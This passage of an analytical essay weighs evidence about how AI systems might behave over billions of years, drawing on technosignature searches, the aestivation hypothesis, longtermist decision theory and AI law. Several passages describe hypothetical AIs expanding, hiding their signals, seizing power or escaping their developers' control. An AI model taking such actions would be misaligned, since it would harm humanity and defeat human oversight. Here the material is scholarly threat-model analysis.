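| 99% | Antimatter | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 16.7 million |

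The fusion launch takes longest because its 15-tonne probes are far heavier than the 5-kilogram antimatter probes, and faster and more numerous than the fission probes. If the payload weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, collecting the energy would take about 900 to 11,400 years, still very short on a cosmic timescale. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their figures for dust and rocket efficiency the most open to challenge. With ten times as much coarse dust in intergalactic space, probes would struggle to get beyond the small group of galaxies around the Milky Way.

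These numbers show that expansion is feasible, but not whether anyone would choose it. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that staying at home requires too much agreement, because every group in every civilisation would have to refrain from expanding, including explorers, missionaries and people fleeing their rulers. A ruling group could stop the others by reaching the galaxies first, but that would itself be expansion. The argument is strong for a divided civilisation but weaker for a singleton, which by definition can restrain everyone else.

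They also admit that expansion could be hard to notice. A probe could enclose a single star in the Milky Way, or put small solar collectors on planets in a dozen systems, and send machines to all the other stars. If the aim was only to keep rivals out, the machines might do nothing visible for billions of years. The paper's case that old AIs could have reached us is therefore stronger than its case that we would know about it.

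### Searches for waste heat

An AI that used starlight would eventually have to release the energy as heat, and machinery near room temperature glows in infrared light with a wavelength of about ten micrometres. A galaxy full of Dyson spheres would therefore look unusually dim in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared. But a dusty galaxy looks much the same, because dust also absorbs starlight and gives it off as heat.

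In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015) searched about 100,000 galaxies for heat from alien technology, using data from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky in the infrared. None of the galaxies could contain a civilisation that turned more than 85% of the starlight into mid-infrared heat. Only 50 were bright enough in the mid-infrared for a figure above 50%, and that brightness alone is weak evidence of technology, since dust and bursts of star formation can also produce it.

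*WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (Huang, Tao and Zhang, 2026) searched 19,617 nearby galaxies for smaller amounts of heat. It concluded that at most about 0.016% of such galaxies could be turning starlight equal to 21% or more of the Milky Way's starlight output into heat at around room temperature. This limit comes from the 3/N rule for a test with no failures, where N is the number of galaxies instead of system-years.

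Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) criticise this method in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*. Huang and colleagues excluded galaxies whose colours suggested a feeding black hole or a burst of star formation, and could have excluded a real civilisation by doing so. They also assumed that every galaxy had the same total brightness when they converted heat into a share of starlight.

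Curtis and colleagues studied only 129 galaxies, but modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each one from its brightness at 24 wavelengths. To find out what they could detect, they ran 1,419 tests on copies of the data, most with a simulated swarm added. They could recognise a swarm that captured 4% to 5% of the starlight in a galaxy that no longer forms many stars, and one that captured about 20% in a spiral galaxy. They could explain the light from every real galaxy without a swarm. They are 95% confident that fewer than 2.6% of galaxies have swarms capturing a quarter of their starlight. This limit is much looser than the one from Huang and colleagues, but it is based on better knowledge of each galaxy.

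Curtis and colleagues note that settlers travelling at only 0.1% to 1% of the speed of light would cross a galaxy in about 1 million to 100 million years, a small part of its age. Nearly every galaxy should therefore be either untouched or fully settled.

These searches could still miss a galaxy filled by a patient civilisation. Curtis and colleagues describe an argument by the astronomer Brian Lacki that a civilisation planning for the long term might prefer small stars, which are numerous and last longest. The few brightest stars give off most of a galaxy's light, so enclosing only the small ones would change its appearance much less than enclosing them all.

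Patient builders could also run their computers colder. In principle, a computer at 30 kelvin can do ten times as much computation per unit of energy as one at 300 kelvin, but it needs 10,000 times the surface area to give off the same amount of heat. According to *Slysh haloes* (2026), a study of waste heat from cold computing, builders short of material would run their machines warm, while those short of energy over cosmic timescales would run them cold. A machine at 30 kelvin gives off most of its heat at wavelengths near 100 micrometres, too long for WISE, which observed nothing beyond 22 micrometres.

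Lacki searched for extremely cold galaxies in 2016 and found none among about three million. The search could detect only completely enclosed galaxies with temperatures just above that of the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe. *Slysh haloes* identifies a gap between the temperatures covered by such searches and those covered by searches for warmer objects. Both might miss a very patient AI whose temperature was in that gap.

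Deliberate hiding would be even harder to rule out. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on how astronomers might find enormous computing systems around black holes, describes infrared heat as the most robust sign of them. But it says such a system might send information elsewhere for processing, or disguise its signals as natural ones.

### Seven stars with too much infrared light

Other astronomers have looked for Dyson spheres around individual stars. In *Project Hephaistos* (2024), Matías Suazo and colleagues searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and found seven candidates. All were small red stars that gave off more infrared light than normal for their kind. Partial swarms capturing 7% to 17% of each star's light would have explained the excess.

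Ren, Garrett and Siemion soon reported radio sources close to three of the candidates, labelled A, B and G, in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024). Small red stars rarely give off steady radio waves that strong, but distant galaxies with feeding black holes often do. WISE can't separate objects within about 6 to 12 arcseconds of each other at the relevant wavelengths, so a dusty galaxy behind a star could make the star seem too bright.

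Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, studied the seven stars and three later additions, H, I and J. The stars seemed ordinary, and the study found no clear explanation for the infrared light. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, compared each star's precise position with that of its infrared glow. They found significant contamination for B and C, weaker signs of it for A, E, F, H and J, and no sign of it for D and I. Earlier observations had already traced G's infrared light to a galaxy behind it.

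Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) then observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope, in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper. Each star had a background galaxy about one arcsecond away that accounted for the extra infrared light. D had passed the test of positions even though its extra light came from a chance alignment, so the clean result for I offers little encouragement.

Suazo and colleagues had considered this problem but underestimated it. They put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying behind any one star at about 1 in 80,000 and applied it only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer infrared wavelengths, which gives two or three chance alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a galaxy added its light. Applying the same chance to all five million stars gives about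 60 alignments. They don't trust that figure either, because other checks would have removed some of those galaxies. But the two calculations show how easily a search of millions of stars can turn up a few chance alignments that look convincing.

Even a real Dyson sphere would have been weak support for predictions about what an AI would do over billions of years. It would have shown that somebody had built on an enormous scale, but not whether an AI was in charge or how long it had kept its goals. One partly enclosed star among millions of untouched neighbours would also have suggested that its builders had stopped, which counts against unlimited expansion.

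### What an empty sky implies

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that there are old AIs close enough to observe, and independently a 50% chance that such AIs would expand visibly. These give four equally likely combinations. An empty sky rules out the one in which old AIs exist and expand. Old AIs would expand visibly in only one of the remaining three, so the forecaster should lower the probability that they would from 1/2 to 1/3.

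More generally, let e be the credence that old AIs exist and x the credence that they would expand visibly. After seeing an empty sky, the credence in visible expansion should be:

P(expand | empty sky) = x(1 − e) / (1 − ex)

| Credence in old AIs before looking | Credence in old AIs after an empty sky | Credence in visible expansion after an empty sky (50% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 9% |
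| 50% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% | 5% | 47% |
| 1% | 0.5% | just under 50% |

A forecaster who thinks old AIs are probably rare learns almost nothing from an empty sky about how they would behave. Only someone who was already confident that they exist has to conclude that they don't expand visibly. We mostly can't tell from an empty sky whether old AIs are rare or exist without expanding visibly, and better telescopes won't help if they only confirm that the sky is empty.

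Evidence about how common AIs are could solve it. If we somehow knew that 100 old AIs had arisen independently within view, and saw no expansion, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such AIs expand visibly. Finding that life starts easily on other planets would help a little, though many things could still prevent life from leading to AI.

The calculation also assumes that expansion would always be visible to us. Suppose instead that half of all expanding AIs would be invisible to our searches because they were cold, scattered or hiding. An empty sky would then lower our credence in any kind of expansion only from the original 50% to 43%. It is therefore stronger evidence against old AIs filling galaxies with warm machinery than against their expanding at all.

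How long an expansion lasts also affects our chance of seeing one. If one galaxy in 1,000 had come under the visible control of an AI at some random time in the past ten billion years, a sample of 20,000 galaxies would include 20 of them. If that control stayed visible for a billion years in each galaxy, we would expect to see two cases today, and the chance of seeing none would be about 14%. If it stayed visible for only a million years, the chance of seeing none would be 99.8%.

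An empty sky is therefore evidence mainly against the combined claim that AIs are common, expand visibly and last. In principle, it is also evidence about the hazard rate of very old AIs, which no experiment on Earth can measure. But we can't calculate that rate from it without knowing how many AIs there have been.

### Life that arises before the frontier

Another reason for caution is that if expanding AIs take over the planets they reach, no observers can evolve there afterwards. Observers like us could then arise only where the expansion hasn't yet arrived, and might see an empty sky even if AIs already occupy much of the universe.

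Hanson and colleagues modelled this selection effect in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). Loud aliens expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. Quiet aliens fail to do at least one of these things. The model covers a simple kind of loud alien, called "grabby" in the paper, that also prevents new civilisations from evolving in its territory.

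The model is meant to explain why humanity seems early. Suppose evolution must complete n very unlikely steps to produce a technological species. The chance that a planet has produced one by time t then grows in proportion to tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Since the smallest stars burn for trillions of years, we should expect most technological species to appear long after today. Grabby aliens would explain why we are here so soon, because once they had filled the universe, a species like ours would have nowhere left to evolve.

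The model has three inputs:

- The number of hard steps, which Hanson and colleagues estimate from the timing of major events in the history of life on Earth.
- How often grabby civilisations appear, which they estimate by assuming that humanity's date is typical of the dates when such civilisations begin.
- The speed of expansion, which must be high, because slow expansions would cover large parts of our sky.

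They think each input can be estimated to within about a factor of four. From these inputs, they estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

How much warning we would get of an expansion depends on its speed. Suppose one begins a billion light years away, and ignore the growth of the universe. Its first light reaches us after a billion years. If the frontier moves at half the speed of light, we then have another billion years to see it coming. At 99% of the speed of light, it arrives only ten million years after its first light. Most places that a frontier this fast hasn't reached have no sign of it yet.

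How much this changes the empty-sky calculation depends on a disputed point about evidence. Suppose a species like ours could have evolved by now in 100 places. If AIs stay at home, all 100 have observers. If AIs expand at nearly the speed of light, they have already taken 40 of the places, and the other 60 have observers. Almost everyone sees an empty sky in either case, so a forecaster who takes our existence for granted should hardly change their mind. A forecaster who also treats our existence as evidence should favour the case with more observers and lower a 50% credence in expansion to 60/160, or about 38%.

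The model starts from the claim that humanity looks very early, but this holds only if planets around small, long-lived stars can produce technological species, and nobody knows whether they can. The estimate of how often grabby civilisations appear also depends on our date being typical.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the assumption that we would see expansion. Self-running machine industry might spread between stars without capturing much of a galaxy's energy, in which case the lack of a visible frontier would be much weaker evidence that nothing is spreading. The paper recommends looking for artefacts nearby, for example in detailed images of the Moon. This is a fair criticism of how the model estimates speed. But quiet expansion also makes the prediction harder to test, and therefore harder to refute, unless searches for artefacts could be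 thorough enough to count against it.

The model has a more basic limit for predicting AI: it assumes that some civilisations expand and last, so it can't establish what share of AIs would do so. Hanson and colleagues also consider the case where loud civilisations develop from quiet ones. They calculate that the chance of a quiet one turning loud would have to be as low as about 1 in 10,000 for us to expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever been active in the Milky Way. Either other civilisations are very rare or nearly all of them stay quiet, and the model doesn't determine which.

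### Waiting for a colder universe

Old AIs might also be nearby but asleep. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković proposed this in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) and called it the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot season. Like the argument from convergent reasons, it starts with something that would help with many goals, in this case computation. An advanced civilisation therefore has a reason to get as much computation as possible out of its resources.

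Computers have to erase information, if only to correct errors, and erasing a bit into surroundings at temperature T takes at least this much energy:

E = k_B T ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The cosmic background radiation is now at about 2.7 kelvin, so a joule is enough for at most about 4 × 10²² erasures. A refrigerator doesn't help, because pumping the heat out uses at least as much energy as the colder computer saves. But the background cools as the universe expands. In a little over a trillion years it will be about 10³⁰ times colder, and a joule would then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that a civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible might gather its resources, go quiet and wait.

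This prediction would be remarkable because it covers a trillion years, follows from a widely shared incentive, and explains the empty sky without requiring old AIs to be rare or uninterested in resources. It also implies, contrary to the usual picture, that the agents that want the most computation are now doing the least.

In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), the physicists Charles Bennett and Jess Riedel, with Hanson, rejected the argument. They found that the argument assumes a computer can get rid of its disorder only by sending it into the background radiation. That may be true in the distant future, but today the universe contains vast systems that are far from their maximum disorder, and a computer can transfer its unwanted bits to them.

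A civilisation has no need to wait for a colder sky before it starts computing. For example, a computer with a blank memory tape can swap each wrong bit for a blank one. A tape with 1,000 blank places can absorb 1,000 wrong bits, whether the computer uses it today or in a trillion years, and a colder sky doesn't add any more blanks. The same one-for-one exchange applies to other ordered systems.

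Both sides of this dispute could agree that advanced agents would want computation. The mistake was about which behaviour would provide more of it, and physicists could find that mistake using decades-old theory. Predictions from incentives can therefore be checked in part, because they include claims about what works, some of which are ordinary physics. But forecasters who agree about what an agent wants can still predict the wrong behaviour.

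Even if the original physics had been right, the prediction would have needed an extremely stable agent. The background will cool by about 6 parts in 100 billion per year, so the amount of computation possible per joule would grow at that rate. An agent that wants the most computation on average should wait only if its yearly risk of never waking is lower than that. It should wait if the risk is 1 in a trillion, but start at once if the risk is 1 in a billion. Two agents with the same goal and the same physics could therefore make opposite choices because one expected to last longer.

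The rebuttal removes one reason for waiting, but an AI might still stay inactive to hide from rivals or because its goal concerns some later event. Those reasons are much less common than a need for computation, so they are a poor explanation for silence across millions of galaxies.

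## Whether such predictions should affect decisions now

Even a true, well-supported prediction about the next billion years is relevant to a decision only if it would change which of today's options is best. For that, the predicted outcome has to depend on what we choose, the difference our choice makes has to last, and shorter-term effects must not already decide which option is best.

The Sun's death fails this test because it will happen whatever anybody does. A law about how companies train AI might affect an AI's goals a century from now. But if those goals would later end up the same with or without the law, the law won't change what the AI does in a billion years.

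Near-term effects alone are often enough to decide what to do now. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and lowers the chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive by 1 in 10,000. It would save 800,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. US agencies routinely approve safety rules that cost several million dollars per death prevented, so the programme is worthwhile even if nothing after this century matters. If it lowered the chance by only 1 in 100 billion, each life saved would cost $125 billion, and only the value of a long future could justify the expense.

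### How the value of acting depends on persistence

Longtermism is roughly the view that improving the distant future should be one of our main moral concerns today. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether this view survives the objection that nobody can foresee the effects of present actions that far ahead. He concentrates on attempts to put the world into a lasting better state. Such an attempt needs a state much better than the alternative, some way to make it more likely, and a low chance of losing it afterwards. The alternative has to be lasting too. If a country would have adopted a good constitution fifty years later anyway, adopting it now makes a difference for only those fifty years.

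It is easy to make a difference that lasts, but hard to find one that is also important. Tarsney notes that he could bury a corrosion-resistant object deep underground and be fairly confident that it would still be there in a million years.

Let Δp be the amount by which an action raises the chance of the better state, and let r be the yearly rate of events that cancel the difference. If the better state is worth v more per year than the alternative, the expected gain is:

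Δp × ∫ v·e^(−rt) dt = Δp·v / r

The integral adds up the value of all future years, each weighted by the chance that the difference still exists. If civilisation expands through space at a steady speed, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and its value may grow in proportion. With c·t³ in place of v, the gain becomes:

Δp × ∫ c·t³·e^(−rt) dt = 6·Δp·c / r⁴

A tenfold fall in r now multiplies the gain by 10,000, because the difference lasts longer and most of the value comes late.

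The rate r is broader than a hazard rate because it includes both events that destroy the better state and events that would have brought it about without us. In this model, if humanity died out and another intelligent species later evolved on Earth, our extinction would stop mattering once that species had built a civilisation.

Tarsney used the model to compare two ways of spending $1 million. The first, public health programmes in poor countries, would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. The second is work to prevent human extinction, such as research on dangerous new pathogens. To estimate Δp, he assumed that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by at least one percentage point by devoting all its labour to the task. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so he set Δp at 2 in 100 trillion. He considered this far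 too pessimistic, since the first efforts usually achieve the most, but he wanted assumptions unfavourable to longtermism.

For a civilisation that stays on Earth, he assumed six billion healthy life-years per year. For one that expands at a tenth of the speed of light, he added 300 million people for each star it reaches. The table gives the value of preventing extinction as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

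| Yearly rate r | Civilisation stays on Earth | Civilisation expands through space |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.0003 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Preventing extinction is the better use of the money if r is below 0.000135 per year (about 1 in 7,400) with expansion, or below 0.000000012 (about 1 in 83 million) without it. Tarsney thought the first threshold plausible but not obviously met, and the second extremely demanding. The fourth-power rule holds between the second and third rows of the expansion column, then weakens for a while because the settlers run out of stars in the Milky Way and have to cross emptier space.

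The thresholds also depend heavily on the cautious inputs. If $1 million could lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion, and the Solar System came to hold 100 times as much value as the Earth does today, an r of 0.006 would be low enough even without expansion.

With expansion, the last few billion years hardly affect the comparison. If r is 1 in 100,000, 99% of the gain comes within about a million years. If r is so low that events a billion years away matter, the gains from earlier years already far exceed those of the health programmes. Tarsney points out that ignoring everything after the first 100 million years would almost never change the answer. So a forecaster deciding whether to care about the far future needs to know whether r is nearer to 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, but not whether it is 1 in a billion or 1 in a trillion.

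Those very low rates matter more when choosing between long-term projects. If one project aims at a state with an r of 1 in 10 billion and another at a state with an r of 1 in a billion, the first is worth about 10,000 times as much, other things being equal. Tarsney suspects that r is usually lower for preventing extinction than for reforming institutions or values, because later generations can more easily undo a reform or achieve it themselves. That difference would shrink if an AI could hold a set of values in place for millions of years, and the values it started with might then matter as much as survival.

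In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay published by Forethought in 2025, MacAskill argues that such a change could come within this century. He thinks institutions enforced by AI, among other developments, could make the effects of early choices last far longer than they have in the past. If he is right, historical rates of change are a poor guide to r, which leaves forecasters with less evidence and no new estimate of r.

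The model also assumes that the better state stays better. Tarsney describes a civilisation that survives for a very long time but shifts between good and bad institutions, so that its survival is worth little on average. He doubts this would happen, because the good and bad periods would have to balance almost exactly. The worry is more serious for predictions about AI, since outward behaviour is easier to predict than inner content. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that an AI will fill the galaxy, but thinks the result is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100. The expected value of the expansion is then zero, however long it lasts.

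### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Nobody knows r, so the calculation must average over its possible values, and the lowest rates dominate the average. Suppose someone who forecasts an expanding civilisation is 99% sure that r is 1 in 1,000 and gives a 1% chance that it is 1 in 100,000. Preventing extinction is then worth about 330 times as much as the health programmes, and almost all of that value comes from the 1% case.

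Tarsney asked how little credence in the favourable possibilities would be enough. He proposed giving at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to expansion through space and, if expansion happens, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance to an r of 1 in a million or lower. Even at those minimums, which give a combined probability of one in a million, preventing extinction is about 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. He thought lower probabilities would be overconfident. One reviewer of the paper suggested probabilities as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ for two of his other assumptions, very fast travel and swarms of solar collectors that power simulated minds. Tarsney admitted that he couldn't refute this from the evidence.

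The case for longtermism can therefore depend on outcomes that will almost certainly never happen. In the example, the million dollars has a 2 in 100 trillion chance of making the difference, and most of the value depends on a further one-in-a-million chance. The chance of both is 2 in 10²⁰. Winning two lotteries with one ticket each, when each ticket has a 1 in 300 million chance, is about 500 times as likely.

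Philosophers call a willingness to act on tiny chances of enormous outcomes fanaticism. As a rough test for it, Tarsney suggests deleting the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small probability, and seeing how much must be deleted before the ranking of the options changes. With his cautious inputs, deleting outcomes with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ or less may be enough to change the ranking. With more optimistic inputs, it might take 10⁻⁸ or more. There is no agreed rule about which probabilities are too small to count.

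He concludes that the longtermist case looks robust if we simply maximise expected value, but that on some reasonable views of the world it depends on minuscule probabilities. He also sees some reason to be longtermists about "thousands or millions" of years rather than billions or trillions, though he would change his mind if someone could show that r is below about 1 in 10 billion.

### The case for acting on long-run effects

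In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill argue that our present choices matter most for their effects on the far future. They agree that the effects of many choices fade with time, but say that some states last extremely long once the world enters them. Extinction is one such state, and a world run by a superintelligent AI might be another, whether the AI seized power or inherited it from a dictator.

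In response to a common complaint about prediction, the forum post *possible misconceptions about strong longtermism* says that considering far-future effects "doesn't necessarily require predicting what will happen in the far future". Someone trying to prevent extinction needs to forecast only whether it might happen soon, because extinction is permanent. This argument works less well for a world run by AI, because the forecaster also has to know that the AI would stay in control and that what it did would differ predictably from what would happen otherwise.

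Greaves and MacAskill compared spending on the far future with buying malaria nets, their example of the best short-term charity, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assumed at least a 0.1% chance this century of a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. They acknowledged that no hard quantitative evidence supports either figure. For asteroids, they had estimates of how often large ones hit the Earth and what it would cost to find the ones not yet detected.

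| Expected number of future lives | Lives saved per $100 on AI safety | Lives saved per $100 on asteroid detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 300,000 |
| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 0.3 |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 | 0.00003 |

The restricted estimate assumes that about ten billion people per century live on Earth for a million years, with no digital minds or settlements in space. Even under these assumptions, AI safety saves more lives than malaria nets. On these figures, 25 billion future lives would be enough for AI safety to match nets, and at ten billion per century it takes 250 years to reach that number. If we counted only the eight billion people alive today, AI safety would still save about a third as many lives as nets.

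A reader who accepts Greaves and MacAskill's estimates of the risk has little need for their estimates of the size of the future, which matter more to a reader who doubts the risk. Greaves and MacAskill consider a case where the chance of catastrophe is 0.001% and $1 billion prevents only 0.001% of catastrophes. If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, $100 then saves an expected 0.001 lives, fewer than if it were spent on malaria nets. If there are 10²⁴, it saves an expected ten million. They call the combination of small risk, small effect and small future unreasonable, but accept that the issue is contentious.

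They also argue that anyone who thinks no present action would help could still pay for research into what would, or save the money for a later generation that knows more. They add that the case for work on AI doesn't depend on the disputed view that it is good to create additional happy people. If a large population will exist under an AI whatever we do, improving its members' lives is good according to many moral theories.

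Greaves and Tarsney point out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments for longtermism establish only a minimal form of it, not one that calls for much larger investments in longtermist priorities. They reach no firm conclusion about which form is more plausible. Their chapter appears in the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*, whose editors describe the subject as effects "thousands or even millions of years hence". So even longtermists usually argue about periods far shorter than the trillions of years that some predictions about AI cover.

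### Not knowing whether an action helps

An action may have enormous long-run effects even when we have no idea whether they will be good or bad. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves distinguishes simple from complex versions of this problem. If you go shopping today instead of tomorrow, you may delay some strangers, change when they conceive their children and so change who lives in the distant future. But you have no reason to expect that one trip will lead to better people than the other. In these simple cases, Greaves argues, we can treat the unforeseeable effects as equally likely whichever option we choose, and so ignore them.

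In complex cases we have reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Research that makes AI safer could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also make AI easier to sell, so that powerful systems arrive before anyone knows how to control them. These effects are not symmetrical, so we can't justify assuming that they cancel out. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* denies that Greaves's distinction holds up, which would leave even the shopping trip in doubt.

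The obvious response is to estimate all the effects anyway and choose the option with the highest expected value. Lewis (2023) recounts in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Greaves allows that this may be correct but thinks the alternatives are worth exploring. Mogensen goes further and suggests that this response is naive, because no single probability can reasonably sum up such deep uncertainty.

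Both explore the alternative of using a set of probabilities. Suppose a programme is worth 100 if it works and −100 if it backfires, and the evidence supports any chance of success between 45% and 60%. Its expected value is then anywhere from −10 to 20. A rival option is certain to be worth 5. Under the maximality rule, you may choose any option unless another is better on every probability in the set. Neither option here is better on every probability, so you may choose either. Adding 3 to the programme's value wouldn't change this.

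In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) examined what this rule implies for charity. If the long-run effects are obscure enough, the rule may permit a donor either to save children from malaria or to grant the wishes of sick children, even though we might expect the donor to prefer the first. He concluded that we lack a compelling decision theory that gives serious weight to the long term, accounts for how uncertain we are, and still supports the usual priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their resources.

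A forum reply, *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, objects that the rule's result depends on where we draw the boundary of the set. In the example, if the lowest reasonable chance of success were 52%, the programme would be worth at least 4 and you could choose either option. At 53%, it would be worth at least 6 and you would have to choose the programme. Nobody could defend a boundary that precisely. This is a good objection to the rule, but it doesn't give us the single number that Mogensen doubts we have.

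Greaves and MacAskill respond to the cluelessness objection more directly. They think it is too pessimistic to say work on AI safety is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They also doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities would include one on which spending $100 on AI saves only 0.001 lives, though they are less sure of this than of the same claim about a single probability. Their first answer is convincing about the near term, where researchers can check whether a method makes a system easier to control, but nobody can check this over a million years.

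The hardest version of the problem concerns possibilities that nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages trying to improve the distant future, who might have spread Christianity by force and never considered the benefits of science. We may be overlooking something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that we can include a catch-all for everything we haven't considered and still act rationally on what we know. But we would have to estimate the catch-all's value as well as its probability. If the known possibilities are worth 1 on average and the catch-all has a 5% chance, the action is good overall only if the catch-all is worth more than −19. It is hard to see what evidence could establish that, and nobody has ever followed the effects of an action for a million years.

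### Doubts about the probabilities

Thorstad raises a different objection to acting now, questioning how likely an AI catastrophe is. Longtermists often name AI as the largest existential risk of this century. If the argument from power-seeking is weak, reducing that risk is less valuable, and work on poverty, global health or climate change becomes relatively more attractive. He adds that the more money and political attention the risk receives, the stronger the argument for it should be.

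Whether his doubts should change the decision depends on how much they lower the estimated risk. Lowering it a hundredfold would reduce Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate from 100 lives per $100 to one, which is still 40 times better than malaria nets. Lowering it ten-thousandfold would make the nets the better choice. On their main estimate, even that reduction leaves 100 million lives per $100. A large enough future can outweigh almost any doubt about the risk, so it is important to decide whether such a future should count in full.

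The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) make a more general objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid impact largely from physical theory. Forecasters have neither a comparable record nor an accepted theory for human extinction by AI, so they state their personal judgement as a number. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments must act under uncertainty. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

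This is persuasive where such policies exist. It helps less with expensive measures, such as halting the development of AI, that are worthwhile only if the risk is substantial. A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to take such a measure, and its decision will imply a rough view of the probability. The objection is also stronger for r than for the chance of a catastrophe this century, because a tenfold error in r can change the answer ten-thousandfold, while a tenfold error in the chance of catastrophe changes it only tenfold.

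### The record of long-range forecasting

A record of correct predictions about the distant future would be a reason to trust people's predictions about AI. Tarsney finds few historical examples of anyone predicting events even centuries ahead. He mentions the founders of family fortunes as possible exceptions, since they may have predicted their effects on distant heirs better than chance.

Studies agree that even over shorter spans, forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they reach. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts often did little better than chance at forecasting political and economic events. He later wrote that their accuracy declined towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Tarsney, following the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, considers this summary too pessimistic, because the experts' accuracy was still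 significantly above chance.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues studied an easier forecasting problem. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster over time. Expertise can therefore help over 25 years if the subject changes slowly and the forecaster understands what drives it, but a billion years is 40 million times as long.

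In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked at studies of past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many forecasts were too vague to score, and few came with probabilities. It is also hard to judge how difficult a question was at the time. A forecaster in 1960 who said that there would still be wars in 2000 was right, but that was easy to predict. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts reaching more than a century ahead.

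The forecasting record doesn't support any claim to know what an AI will do in a billion years, but it can't show that such a prediction is false either. Tetlock's subjects were forecasting human societies, in which many people with different aims compete. A singleton with stable goals might be more predictable, but nobody has had the chance to forecast one.

### A million-year rule for nuclear waste

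Governments have occasionally had to make decisions about extremely long periods. Greaves and MacAskill write that people think about effects hundreds or thousands of years ahead on only two subjects, climate change and nuclear waste. The best-known example is Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the US government planned to bury spent reactor fuel that would stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years.

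Congress asked the National Academies for advice on the safety standard. In the resulting 1995 report, *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards*, the Academies' committee judged that scientists could assess most of the site's physical and geological behaviour for about a million years, because its geology would remain stable for roughly that long. But the committee found no scientific basis for predicting how people would live over such a period, or how likely they were to drill into the waste by accident.

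The committee proposed that regulators plan anyway, by choosing reasonable assumptions about people as a matter of policy and calculating what would happen if somebody drilled into the repository. The Environmental Protection Agency later set radiation limits for the full million years. The limits are meant to protect an imagined person who eats and lives like the present residents of a nearby town and drinks two litres of local well water a day. The agency tells engineers to allow for changes in geology and climate but not to forecast changes in society, human biology or technology.

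The assumption gave engineers a definite test, though nobody at the agency believed that people would live like that for a million years. A repository that passed the test would probably protect many other kinds of people too. Political opposition stopped the project around 2010, only 15 years after a report on the rock's future over a million years.

The comparison with Yucca Mountain gives qualified support to long-range planning for AI. Planners can use physics to work out how far probes could travel, and assume how whoever launches them will behave. But the danger at Yucca Mountain came from the waste, whose decay physicists understand very well, and people were only its possible victims. With AI, the danger comes from the agent's own behaviour, so a standard that assumed that behaviour would leave out most of what planners need to know.

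### What AI laws assume

The main AI laws so far don't depend on claims about the next billion years. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incidents covered include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

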